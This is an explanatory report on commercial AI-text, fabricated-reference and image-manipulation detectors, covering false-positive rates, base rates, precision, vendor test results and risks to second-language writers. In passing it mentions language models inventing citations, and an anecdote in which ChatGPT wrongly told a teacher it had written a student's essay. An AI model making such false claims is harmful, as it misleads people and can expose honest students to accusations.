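# Commercial detectors of AI-generated text, fabricated references and manipulated images: error rates, vendor incentives and use

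## What the tools are and what a flag means

Commercial AI detectors are software that examines a piece of work and reports signs that AI produced it, or that somebody invented or altered part of it. Universities run them on student essays, publishers on manuscripts, and online platforms on reviews and posts. The text detectors date from the weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when a good take-home essay stopped being much evidence that the student could write one. Software that looks for duplicated images in scientific papers is older. Products that check whether a cited work exists are mostly newer, and customers buy them because language models often make up references.

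Whatever material a detector checks, its main output is a flag, which marks an item as suspect before any person has judged it. How far a flag can be trusted depends as much on the share of checked items that really are AI-made as on the detector's error rates, and no vendor can know that share in advance.

### Text, references and images

A text detector takes a passage and returns a score. Most commercial ones are classifiers, meaning that the company trains a neural network on many human and AI texts until it can tell them apart. Pangram, a leading vendor, pairs human text from before 2021 with AI text, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pangram Labs raises $9M to launch more accurate AI detection* (2026). The network learns patterns of style. Unlike a plagiarism checker, it has no stored original to compare with the passage, and it has no record of who typed it.

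Besides Pangram, four detectors come up often. Turnitin, which already ran plagiarism checks at many universities, added an AI score to the same report. GPTZero began as a Princeton student's winter-break project. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'We don't want to be a policeman of the Internet'* that it has more than 20 million registered users and has agreed to be sold to Superhuman, formerly Grammarly. Originality.ai sells mainly to website owners and marketers, and Copyleaks sells plagiarism and AI checks to schools and companies.

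A buyer no longer strictly needs a specialised product. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave general-purpose AI models a single document and a plain prompt, with no web access or other tools. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-generated texts, the same as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged about 0.01% of the English human ones. It also quoted the passages behind its verdict, which Pangram does not do. One author works at Pangram Labs, which has a commercial interest in the opposite result.

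Reference checkers split a bibliography into entries, look each one up in databases of published work, and flag the entries that have no good match. Grounded AI sells this service to scholarly publishers. GPTZero offers it too, and in January 2026 its staff reported more than 100 invented citations in accepted conference papers.

Image screeners check the figures in scientific manuscripts. Proofig looks for repeated panels, including rotated or cropped copies, and for traces of editing. Imagetwin is best known for comparing figures with a large database of published ones. Both now also look for AI-generated images.

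These products differ most in how easily a person can check a flag. An editor can search for the title of a flagged reference and usually find out within minutes whether it exists. Two panels flagged as duplicates can be compared side by side. An instructor with a flagged essay has no original to compare it with, only the essay and the score. Flags for AI-generated images have the same weakness. Judging a flag on text therefore depends mostly on the detector's error statistics, so it is important that they are accurate.

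### The vendor, the institution and the writer

Every use of a detector involves a vendor, an institution that pays, and a writer whose text the software scores. The institution chooses the product and decides what follows a flag. At the University of Wisconsin–Superior, for example, when an instructor turns on Turnitin's plagiarism check for an assignment, an AI score automatically appears beside the submission, according to the university's *Canvas* guide. The student is not a party to the contract and has no say over how high a score has to be before it counts.

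The two mistakes also harm different people. If the software misses an AI essay, the institution awards a grade that the student did not earn, and honest classmates suffer a little by comparison. If it flags an honest essay, the writer may face a hearing. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025), an article on the vendor Pangram's own site, calls a false positive far worse than a false negative. But an institution can easily count the students who confess to cheating after a flag, and it may never find out which of the other flags were wrong, so it gets much better feedback on the software's successes than on its false alarms.

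*Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) compared what students and teachers wrote about generative AI in Reddit communities. Students discussed detectors more often than teachers did (31.9% against 20.4%), and posts about detectors showed the largest rise in negative emotion among students. Much of the worry was about accusations that had not happened yet. Reddit users select themselves and nobody verified their stories, so these figures measure anxiety and are weak evidence about error rates. Detectors were also not the only problem. One student described a teacher who asked ChatGPT whether it had written the essay, and ChatGPT answered that it had.

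### From a score to a flag

Two economists at the University of Chicago, Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, set out the standard definitions before testing Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. Let y = 1 stand for an AI-written text and y = 0 for a human one, and let s be the detector's score, from 0 to 1. The detector raises a flag when s reaches the threshold τ. Then:

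FPR(τ) = Pr[s ≥ τ | y = 0]

FNR(τ) = Pr[s < τ | y = 1]

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine items that the detector wrongly flags. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of AI-made items that it fails to flag, and the detection rate is one minus the FNR. Raising the threshold reduces both correct and false flags, so the FPR falls and the FNR rises. A better detector has a lower FNR at the same FPR, because its scores for human and AI texts overlap less.

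A detector's false-positive rate (FPR) can depend heavily on the setting used. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on applications to an American master's program in public policy. The essays from 2020 to 2022 were submitted before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, so the team counted every flag on them as false. In its strictest setting, which requires the label "AI" with high confidence, GPTZero flagged 0.1% of the 2020 essays. When the team also counted the label "mixed", at any level of confidence, the rate was 1.4%, about fourteen times as high. An FPR quoted for GPTZero is therefore incomplete without the setting.

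The strict setting flagged 29.4% of the 2025 essays and the loose one flagged 53.7%. Nobody knows which of those essays are genuine, so these are flag rates, not error rates. Much of the gap is probably real AI use that the strict setting misses.

The same detector score can mean different things for different kinds of text, so it can't be read directly as the probability that the writer used AI. Jabarian and Imas calculated the threshold that best separated human from AI passages for each kind of text. For Pangram, it was 0.0021 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for excerpts from novels. With those thresholds, a score of 0.5 would flag a review but not a novel excerpt. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of detection, points out that even a well-calibrated probability depends on how common someone decided AI text should be in the calibration data, and the proportion in an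 instructor's class may be quite different.

Turnitin's percentage can also be confusing. Turnitin describes it as the amount of AI writing detected in a document, while UW-Superior tells its instructors that a higher score means AI is more likely to have generated or manipulated the submission. The amount of AI writing and the likelihood that AI was used are different measures. An instructor who sees "30%" needs to know whether it means that part of the essay was flagged, as when a student pastes in one AI paragraph, or that the whole essay reads faintly like a chatbot's.

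Turnitin also sets a threshold for its customers. For scores below 20%, the report shows an asterisk instead of a number, and since July 2024 it highlights no text, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide for staff. In an early round of changes, the company raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words and changed how it adds up the first and last few sentences of a document, where it had seen more false positives.

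False positive rates also depend on whether they are counted per document or per sentence. *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, by Turnitin's chief product officer, Chechitelli, gives a rate of under 1% per document, for documents that score 20% or more, but about 4% per sentence. At 4%, a human-written essay of 50 sentences contains two misjudged sentences on average. The 20% threshold hides most such cases, but when a report does highlight sentences, an instructor who asks a student to account for one of them is relying on a result with the higher, per-sentence error rate.

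### Sorting 10,000 essays

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, and AI wrote 10% of them. That 10% is the base rate, the share of checked items that are AI-made. Suppose also that the detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%.

| | AI-written (1,000) | Human-written (9,000) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged (990)** | 900 right flags | 90 wrong flags |
| **Not flagged (9,010)** | 100 misses | 8,910 rightly left alone |

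The error rates come from the columns. The detector flags 90 of the 9,000 human essays, an FPR of 1%, and misses 100 of the 1,000 AI essays, an FNR of 10%. Precision comes from the top row and is the share of flags that are correct, here 900 out of 990, or 91%. The other 9% of flags fall on honest students' essays. Vendors quote the error rates because they can measure them by running the detector on texts of known origin, but someone who has to interpret a flag needs to know the precision.

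If only the FPR changes, the detector wrongly flags 360 essays at 4%, and 29% of all flags are wrong. At 0.01%, the "1 in 10,000" that Pangram has advertised, it wrongly flags about one essay and correctly flags 900. People who handle the flags would regularly see false accusations at the higher rate and hardly ever at the lower one.

The base rate matters just as much. If AI wrote only 2% of the essays, the detector correctly flags 180. At an FPR of 1% it also wrongly flags 98, so 35% of flags are wrong, even though the software is the same. Raising the FPR to 4% gives 392 wrong flags, which means most flags are wrong, while lowering it to 0.01% gives only about one. The base rate therefore hardly matters when the FPR is very low, but at 1% it determines whether a flag is strong or weak evidence.

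A short formula covers all these cases:

right flags per wrong flag = (AI items ÷ human items) × (detection rate ÷ FPR)

With a detection rate of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the second bracket equals 90. At a base rate of 10%, there are nine human essays for each AI one, so the detector makes ten right flags for each wrong one. At a base rate of 2%, it makes only about 1.8. *Who Wrote This?* gives an example with a detection rate of 95% and an FPR of 5%. If AI wrote 1% of 10,000 essays, the detector makes 95 right flags and about 495 wrong ones, a precision of 16%. If AI wrote half of them, the precision is 95%.

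People are bad at judging what a positive result means, even when they have training. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a well-known example from breast cancer screening, in which 1% of the women screened have cancer and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. Physicians asked for this percentage often give 80%, the test's detection rate. An instructor who has read that a detector is "99% accurate" and sees a flag is in much the same position, probably with less training in statistics.

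### What "99% accurate" leaves out

Accuracy is the share of all items, flagged or not, that the detector classifies correctly. Among the 10,000 essays, 99% accuracy means 100 mistakes, which could be misses, false flags or a mix of both. If all 100 are misses, the detector flags 900 essays, all of them correctly. If all 100 are false flags, it catches every AI essay but also flags 100 honest students. Software that never flags anything would be 90% accurate on these essays, and 98% accurate if AI had written only 2% of them.

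A detector's reported accuracy also depends on the mix of texts in the test. Many evaluations use equal numbers of human and AI texts. On such a test, a detector with an FPR of 2% and no misses is 99% accurate. In a set of 10,000 essays with a base rate of 2%, the same detector would correctly flag 200 AI essays and wrongly flag 196 human ones. About half of its flags would be wrong, even though the vendor's 99% figure is true of the test.

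In its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), Pangram tested its competitors and reported accuracies below 95% for both GPTZero and Originality.ai. GPTZero missed 10.02% of AI texts, while Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9.24% of human texts. Pangram added that with such a high false-positive rate, most flags would be wrong, because most text is still written by humans. These are a rival's measurements of products that have since changed, but they show that detectors can err in opposite directions, so a buyer needs both the false-positive and false-negative rates.

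### When nobody knows the base rate

An institution seldom knows its base rate, and figures from elsewhere are a poor substitute. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, but only 11.6% of pages on the web's best-connected sites did. They also cite an audit of American newspapers from the summer of 2025 that detected AI use in roughly 9% of articles. In the admissions data, GPTZero's strict setting flagged at least one essay from 56% of the 2025 applicants. The rate may be close to zero in a seminar of fifteen students who discuss their drafts every week.

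An institution knows its flag rate, which is enough for a rough check. Wrong flags can't exceed the FPR times the number of items checked, so the share of flags that are wrong is at most the FPR divided by the flag rate. In the example above, the flag rate is 9.9% and the FPR is 1%, so at most about 10% of flags are wrong (the true figure is 9%). If the same detector flags only 1.2% of a department's essays, more than four in five of those flags are probably false. The result is better for the admissions essays. GPTZero's strict setting flagged at most 0.3% of essays in any year before applicants had ChatGPT, and 29.4% in 2025. On these figures, at most about 1% of the 2025 flags are wrong.

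That last step assumes that people who write without AI still write as they did in 2022, but several years of reading chatbot prose may have changed how they write. To allow for this, Visokay and colleagues let the detectors' error rates shift over time in their model. Their results also show why a flag rate shouldn't be read as the base rate. For the years before ChatGPT, the raw share of pages flagged by an open version of Pangram was well above their corrected estimate, partly because of false flags and partly because of how they had drawn the sample.

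### One student, thirty essays

Precision describes a set of essays, but a student cares about the chance of being falsely flagged at least once during a degree. If every honest essay has the same false positive rate (FPR) and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag over k essays is 1 − (1 − FPR)^k. Over thirty essays, that chance is 0.3% at an FPR of 0.01%, 26% at 1% and 71% at 4%.

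A detector that wrongly flags one in a hundred honest essays will flag about one in four honest students over a degree with 30 essays. Among 1,000 honest students, it will produce about 300 false flags, and about 36 students will receive two or more. A disciplinary office that treats a second flag as the start of a pattern would be wrong about all 36.

For the admissions essays, of which each applicant submitted about five, treating false flags as independent was a decent approximation. In the loose setting, GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.4% of the 2020 essays. If the errors were independent, 6.8% of applicants should have had at least one false flag, and 6.4% did. Pangram, counting its "mixed" label, wrongly flagged 2.8% of the 2022 essays. At least one false flag affected 11.9% of applicants, compared with the 13.2% expected under independence. Both figures are slightly lower than predicted,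 which would happen if false flags tended to fall on the same people, but the gaps are about the size of the sampling error.

It will probably fail elsewhere, because a person's style carries over from one essay to the next, and so do habits such as running every draft through the same grammar software. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) turns this into a mathematical bound. The argument uses total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources of text give to any set of texts. The texts a detector flags are one such set, so if it flags 80% of AI output, and a student's natural writing is within a distance of 0.05 of AI output, it must also flag at least 75% of the student's honest essays. If 10% of students write like that, the average FPR across all students is at least 7.5%, or about 750 false accusations when 10,000 students each hand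 in one essay. No improvement in the software can lower this minimum as long as it still catches 80% of AI text.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on the 10% figure. The paper leaves that share as an empirical question, and the same inequality can be used to put an upper limit on it. If a detector catches 97% of AI text and has an average false positive rate of 0.03%, then at most about one writer in 3,000 can write so much like a chatbot that no detector could tell the difference. Desai and colleagues measured rates close to these for Pangram 4.1 on English documents, so such writers must be rare, at least among the people who produced those documents. With a weaker detector, the group at risk may be a good deal larger, because a cruder classifier can mistake many more honest writers' work for AI text.

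Dependence concentrates false flags on fewer students. If 20 of the 1,000 honest students draw a false flag on half their essays and the other 980 never do, the average FPR is still 1% and the total is still 300 false flags. But only those 20 students come under suspicion, with about fifteen flags each. Anyone who assumes the flags are independent will see overwhelming proof of cheating, when the detector has made the same mistake fifteen times.

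A second detector does not always help. Visokay and colleagues considered using the commercial Pangram 4 alongside the open version of Pangram, but decided that the two detectors' errors were too closely correlated for Pangram 4 to count as an independent check. Two detectors developed from the same earlier model, or trained on similar data, can agree because they make the same mistake.

### What a clean test can prove

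This arithmetic takes the FPR as given, but the best detectors now have an FPR so low that it is hard to measure. Many tests end with no false flags, which does not mean that the true rate is zero. Medicine has had a rule of thumb for this problem for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applies this rule to surgery. If surgeons have seen no deaths in n operations, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n, which is the upper limit at 95% confidence for n above 30.

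If a tool's true FPR is p, the chance that it flags none of n genuine items is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If p were above 3/n, the tool would flag at least one of them more than 95% of the time. A test with no false flags therefore makes an FPR above 3/n implausible, but it doesn't rule out lower rates.

*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts each, found no false flags, and reported a "zero false positive rate". By the rule of three, 200 texts with no false flags support only an FPR below 1.5%. At 1.5%, a detector would wrongly flag 135 of the 9,000 honest essays in the pile of 10,000 above. Desai and colleagues found no false flags from Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 human documents, which supports an FPR below about 0.03%, or at most about three wrong flags among those 9,000 essays. Gemini 4 Carbon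 made one error on the same documents. That one error raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, here 0.05%, so the data don't show which of the two detectors is better, as Desai and colleagues note.

Confirming "1 in 10,000" in this way takes about 30,000 genuine items with no false flags. A detector whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 would make three errors on average in 30,000 items, and would make none only one time in twenty. Only a detector with a true rate well below the claimed one is likely to pass. Confirming the "1 in 24,000" that Pangram advertises for its newer model would take about 73,000 genuine items with no false flags.

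The rule also assumes that the items are independent and resemble the ones the buyer will check. If errors tend to recur with the same writer, thirty thousand essays by 1,000 students provide much weaker evidence than thirty thousand by different people. The rule also requires a fixed threshold. Jabarian and Imas recorded no false flags from Pangram on 192 résumés, which would normally support an FPR below 1.6%. But they chose each detector's threshold using the same texts they scored, so that each product could perform at its best, and this biases the result slightly in Pangram's favor.

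Resemblance is the harder condition to meet. The 200 texts in Allaham and Diakopoulos's check were research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles, and included no student essays. Desai and colleagues excluded all non-English text because they could not rule out machine translation. Pangram's own false positive rates, as Emi lists them, range from 0.0% for political speeches and film scripts to 0.23% for recipes. The rate for academic essays is 0.004%, so by the company's count a human-written recipe is more than fifty times as likely to be falsely flagged as a human-written essay.

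## Measuring how often text detectors are wrong

The kind of human text a detector mistakes for AI output depends on what the detector measures. Most detectors either score how predictable the wording is or use a neural network trained on examples of human and AI text. Predictability scores contributed heavily to detectors' bad reputation in 2023. The low error rates of 2025 and 2026 come mostly from trained networks.

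### Scoring how predictable the wording is

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then choosing among the likely ones. The same model can score a finished text. The detector runs the passage through it and records, for each of the N words, the probability p that the model gave to the word the writer actually used. Perplexity combines these into one number:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(word | all earlier words) ]

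If every word had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so their text usually has a lower perplexity than human prose. Its perplexity also varies less from sentence to sentence, since people will follow a plain sentence with an odd one. Detectors measure this variation as "burstiness".

Early versions of GPTZero measured a text's perplexity, or how hard it was for a language model to predict, and its burstiness, the standard deviation of its sentences' perplexity scores. They classified text as AI-generated when both were low. According to *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023), GPTZero calculated perplexity with a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, regardless of which chatbot had produced the text.

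Human text can also be predictable, for reasons such as a small vocabulary, a formal register or a standard format. Newer tools try to correct for this. Binoculars, a free research detector, divides a passage's perplexity by a second quantity, which measures how unlikely one language model's predictions for the same passage are according to another model. If the topic makes the wording hard to predict, both numbers go up, so the ratio changes less than perplexity alone.

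Detectors performed poorly in 2023, mostly because they missed so much AI-generated text. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) tested GPTZero on research abstracts. GPTZero correctly classified 98.1% of the human-written abstracts but only 24.3% of those by ChatGPT. Its detection rate fell from 42.5% to 8.1% as ChatGPT received more information to work from. OpenAI released its own detector and withdrew it the same year because it was too inaccurate. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* cites this as one reason people came to regard detectors as unreliable.

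### Retraining on false flags

Pangram trains a classifier instead of relying on perplexity. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* describes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. Language models write a "mirror" of each human text in a starting set, meaning an AI text that closely matches its content. Topic then gives the network little help in telling the two apart.
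2. The company trains a first classifier on this mixture. It soon stops improving, because most of the examples are trivially easy.
3. The classifier scores a much larger pool of human texts, and the company collects the ones it wrongly flags.
4. Language models write mirrors of those texts too. The company adds both to the training set and trains again.

Engineers call the third step hard-negative mining. It avoids the prohibitive cost of creating mirrors for tens of millions of human texts, and it concentrates training on the human writing that most resembles AI output. It also explains how a false-positive rate (FPR) can fall so low. However, the correction only covers the kinds of writing in the pool, so a genre or language missing from it may still draw many false flags.

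It isn't always clear which design a product uses. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes Originality.ai as a trained classifier and GPTZero as relying on perplexity and burstiness. But Allaham and Diakopoulos, citing a 2026 paper by GPTZero, describe it as a hierarchical classifier. Their description is probably closer to the current product. If so, many criticisms of GPTZero from 2023 concern a method it no longer depends on.

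### Why writing from before ChatGPT makes the best test

To measure a detector's false positive rate, a tester needs texts that were certainly written by humans. A text's date is much better evidence of this than the writer's word, because some writers will lie about using AI. Hardly anyone wrote essays or web pages with a language model before ChatGPT, so a tester can count nearly every flag on older writing as false.

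The method biases the measured error rate in both directions. A little machine text from GPT-2 and GPT-3 was already online, and a detector that correctly flags it is counted as wrong. Published text can also make the error rate look too low, because the vendor may have trained on it, and a detector will rarely flag text that it has learned to classify as human. Jabarian and Imas took their human passages from six public datasets, and Pangram trains on human text from before 2021. GPTZero says that it trains on data from similar sources, though it doesn't explicitly name these datasets. Old writing that was never public avoids this second problem, so the admissions essays described below are especially valuable.

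To measure how much AI text a detector misses, testers have to generate AI text themselves, because old writing contains none. The false-negative rate (FNR) then depends heavily on which model they use and what they ask it to write.

### Error rates on published prose

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages, all from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart to every passage, similar in length and content. The two economists then ran three commercial detectors and a free one, a version of the RoBERTa language model trained to recognize output from GPT-2. With the threshold at 0.5 for all four, they got these error rates:

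| Detector | FPR | FNR, lowest to highest of the four AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.11% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The free model catches nearly all AI text only because it flags nearly everything. Pangram had the fewest false positives, and the paper ranks it clearly first overall, but its lead is smaller than the ranking suggests. At this threshold, GPTZero missed less text from three of the four AI models than Pangram did. Pangram's advantage was that it flagged no human passages, while GPTZero flagged about 14.

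Because a score of 0.5 means something different on each product's scale, the paper also compares the detectors without a fixed threshold. It measures how often a randomly chosen AI passage scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. For Pangram, this figure was at least 99.8% for every combination of genre and AI model. The lowest figures for Originality.ai and GPTZero were 98.4% and 96%, both on restaurant reviews.

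The paper's most useful idea for a buyer is the policy cap. The institution first decides what rate of false accusations it can tolerate, say an FPR of 0.5%. The tester then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet that cap and compares how much AI text each one misses. Pangram was the only product that met a 0.5% cap without losing much of its ability to catch AI text. GPTZero and Originality.ai did poorly under the strictest caps and much better at 1%. At the strictest cap, 0.01%, Pangram still missed only about 1% of the text from most of the AI models. But with 1,992 human passages, a single false flag is a rate of 0.05%, so meeting the 0.01% cap just means having no false flags in this sample. By the rule of three, that supports only an FPR below about 0.15%.

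GPTZero objected that the economists had used the wrong score from its software. They took the field that averages the scores of individual sentences, which the company says should not be used to classify whole documents. The objection is especially serious for the policy-cap results. GPTZero's FPR stayed at 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so meeting a 0.5% cap required a threshold above 0.9, where the choice of field could change the results considerably.

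GPTZero then ran its December 2025 model on the same passages, using its document-level labels. It reported one false positive for each product and, among the 7,968 AI texts, 52 misses for its own model and 85 for Pangram, a difference of less than half a percentage point. These figures don't settle which product is better, because GPTZero chose the comparison and used a newer version of its own model, while its description of Pangram's labels suggests that it used Pangram's results from the time of the original study. GPTZero also had only 6,879 of 9,960 predictions for Originality.ai, so the low score it reported for that product is weak evidence.

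Epoch AI tested newer versions of the detectors, from June 2026, on 495 human passages of about 500 words each. It took five passages from each of 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, and archived copies showed that the passages were written before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero didn't flag any of them or label any "mixed". Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. Sixteen of those were fiction, almost one in ten of the fiction passages tested.

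Pangram flagged none of the 495 passages, which supports an FPR below about 0.6%, or a weaker limit if errors tend to recur with the same author. This is consistent with Pangram's much lower advertised rate but doesn't confirm it. Originality.ai's result is harder to reconcile with the earlier test, in which it wrongly flagged about 0.1% of passages overall and did well on novels. Those novels dated from before 2000, so the two tests used different kinds of fiction. The product had probably changed too. In the 2025 test it missed up to 37% of plain AI text and rarely flagged human prose, while in 2026 it missed almost no plain AI text but flagged far more human prose. A lower threshold for flagging text would produce this pattern, but Epoch AI's test can't confirm that cause.

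Very short texts are harder to classify. Among passages of fewer than 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found FPRs of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews. Originality.ai did not return scores for some of these passages. A flag on a two-sentence review or a short written answer is therefore much weaker evidence than a flag on an essay.

### Admissions essays and the "mixed" label

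Famous authors and old novels are poor stand-ins for student work. The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied are much closer to it. Applicants wrote these texts of 250 to 500 words in private and for a purpose that mattered to them. The team ran GPTZero's model 3.9 and Pangram's version 3.1 on all of them. For the essays from before ChatGPT, the FPRs were:

| What counts as a flag | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
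|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

Both products rarely labeled a genuine essay "AI". Counting "mixed" as a flag raised Pangram's false positive rate from at most 0.1% to between 1.4% and 2.8%. It also affected GPTZero's results more than accepting lower confidence did. This is probably because one suspicious passage can be enough for a "mixed" verdict, so each extra paragraph adds another chance of a false positive. If an institution opens a case whenever the report shows anything other than "human", the highest false positive rate in the table for its product applies.

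These figures also show how much the choice of test material matters. At its lowest rate for essays, 1.4%, Pangram would have labelled about seven of Epoch AI's 495 human passages "mixed", but it labelled none that way. The tests used slightly different versions of Pangram, which may explain some of the difference. Personal statements may also look more like chatbot prose than published writing does, since they are earnest, tidy and follow a familiar pattern. Or the vendors may have trained on the published passages or similar text, making them easier to classify. Nobody has established how much each explanation contributes, but the higher error rates are the safer guide for anyone who checks student essays.

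The rates for 2022 are slightly higher than those for the other years. The deadline that year fell one day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Isley and colleagues assume that almost no applicants used it or an older model. If a few did, some of that year's flags were correct and the true FPR is slightly lower.

The paper's appendix reports that the team removed headers, essay prompts and leftover formatting before scoring the essays. This cleaning changed the label of 1,015 essays, 2.7% of the total, and 865 of those went from AI to non-AI. The count covers all six years, so some of these essays may really have been AI-written, but the changes still show that material around an essay can affect its label. An instructor who uploads a student's file as submitted usually includes the header and the question too. GPTZero gave the team free access to its software, though the team published unfavorable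 results as well as favorable ones.

### Do two detectors make the same mistakes?

The largest test of false positives used web pages that the Common Crawl archive had captured from 2019 through 2021, when language models wrote almost no web text. Visokay and colleagues ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 of these pages, chosen at random, and counted a "mixed" result as a flag. Pangram flagged two pages, a rate of 0.01%, and the sample is large enough to rule out a rate much above 0.03%.

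The open version of Pangram, a free model from the same company, did far worse, flagging 1,593 of the same 20,100 pages (about 8%). The team had set its threshold to flag 1% of human text in a standard English-language benchmark, but across the full set of old pages it flagged 4.5% of the English-only ones and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The false flags clustered within particular websites, which suggests that the model was reacting to page templates more than to prose. A threshold tuned on clean benchmark text can thus produce four or more times the intended rate of false flags on real material, and a free model may perform very differently from the commercial product of the same name.

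Visokay and colleagues ran both open Pangram, a trained classifier, and Binoculars, which measures how predictable text is, on the same 1.77 million English and bilingual pages from before 2022. If the two detectors made mistakes independently, about 5,422 pages would have been flagged by both. In fact 5,278 were, so there was no sign that the detectors tended to err on the same pages, which suggests that a second detector adds information.

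Requiring both detectors to agree therefore reduces false flags. Open Pangram alone wrongly flagged roughly one in ten of these pages, but both detectors flagged only about 3 in 1,000. Requiring agreement also misses more AI-written text. On a large benchmark of English text written entirely by AI, each detector caught about 72%, and their misses overlapped somewhat. Based on those figures, a rule requiring both flags would catch only about 58%.

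Two trained classifiers from one company are less useful together. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that open Pangram also missed, but only 4% of those that open Pangram caught, so the earlier warning about correlated errors applies to their misses. Pangram 4 falsely flagged only two human-written pages, and open Pangram flagged neither, which is too few to tell whether their false flags are correlated. An instructor who wants a second opinion would do better with a detector that works differently. However, the independence Visokay and colleagues found may not carry over to essays, where the same formulaic paragraph could cause errors in both designs.

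### AI text that gets through

The leading detectors almost always catch chatbot text that was written from an ordinary prompt and handed in unedited. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write passages, some from a basic prompt and some in imitation of a particular author. It counted a passage as detected only if the detector labelled it "AI" without qualification.

| Missed passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
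|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt (297 passages) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitating an author (297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Scientific passages among the imitations (99) | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Most of the imitations that Pangram and GPTZero missed were scientific. Of the 99 fiction imitations, Pangram missed one and GPTZero missed two. Both did worst on Gemini's scientific imitations, with Pangram missing 16 of 33 and GPTZero 12. Counting "mixed" as a detection would reduce Pangram's misses from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. A university that counts Pangram's "mixed" label as a detection would catch some imitations it would otherwise miss, but most of its false flags on genuine essays would come from that label.

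Detectors can miss fewer AI-generated texts on a benchmark than in practice. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 AI-generated texts of known origin. They then tested both products on 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content, and each left about 30% unflagged. That is a very high false negative rate if AI wrote every article, but nobody checked whether it did. Both products called the same 23 or so articles human, whereas independent misses at those rates would overlap on about ten. Either both miss the same kinds of AI-generated text or humans wrote some of the articles, so the 30% is best read as an upper limit on the false negative rate.

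### Writers who use English as a second language

The best-known criticism of detectors is that they wrongly flag the work of people writing in a second language as AI-generated. It comes from a 2023 paper by Liang and colleagues, later included as a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The team ran seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays but classified the American ones almost perfectly.

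Predictability explained much of the gap. TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. The team then changed only the essays' vocabulary. Simpler words made the American essays more likely to be flagged, and richer words made the TOEFL essays less likely to be. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) similarly argues that second-language academic writing has its own recurrent features that make it predictable.

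The 2023 result is good evidence about that year's detectors and a reason to distrust any product that still depends on perplexity, but it is weak evidence about current classifiers. Isley and colleagues looked for the same gap in their admissions data, where 1,580 applicants across the six years had submitted English test scores. They found no evidence that international applicants or people who had taken TOEFL or IELTS were falsely flagged more often. This is the most relevant recent evidence on the leading products, and it is somewhat reassuring. However, GPTZero's strict setting falsely flagged only about thirty applicants from before ChatGPT, so the data could rule out a gap like the one in 2023, but a smaller one might easily go undetected. The applicants were also applying to a competitive graduate program, and their English was presumably better than that of many students.

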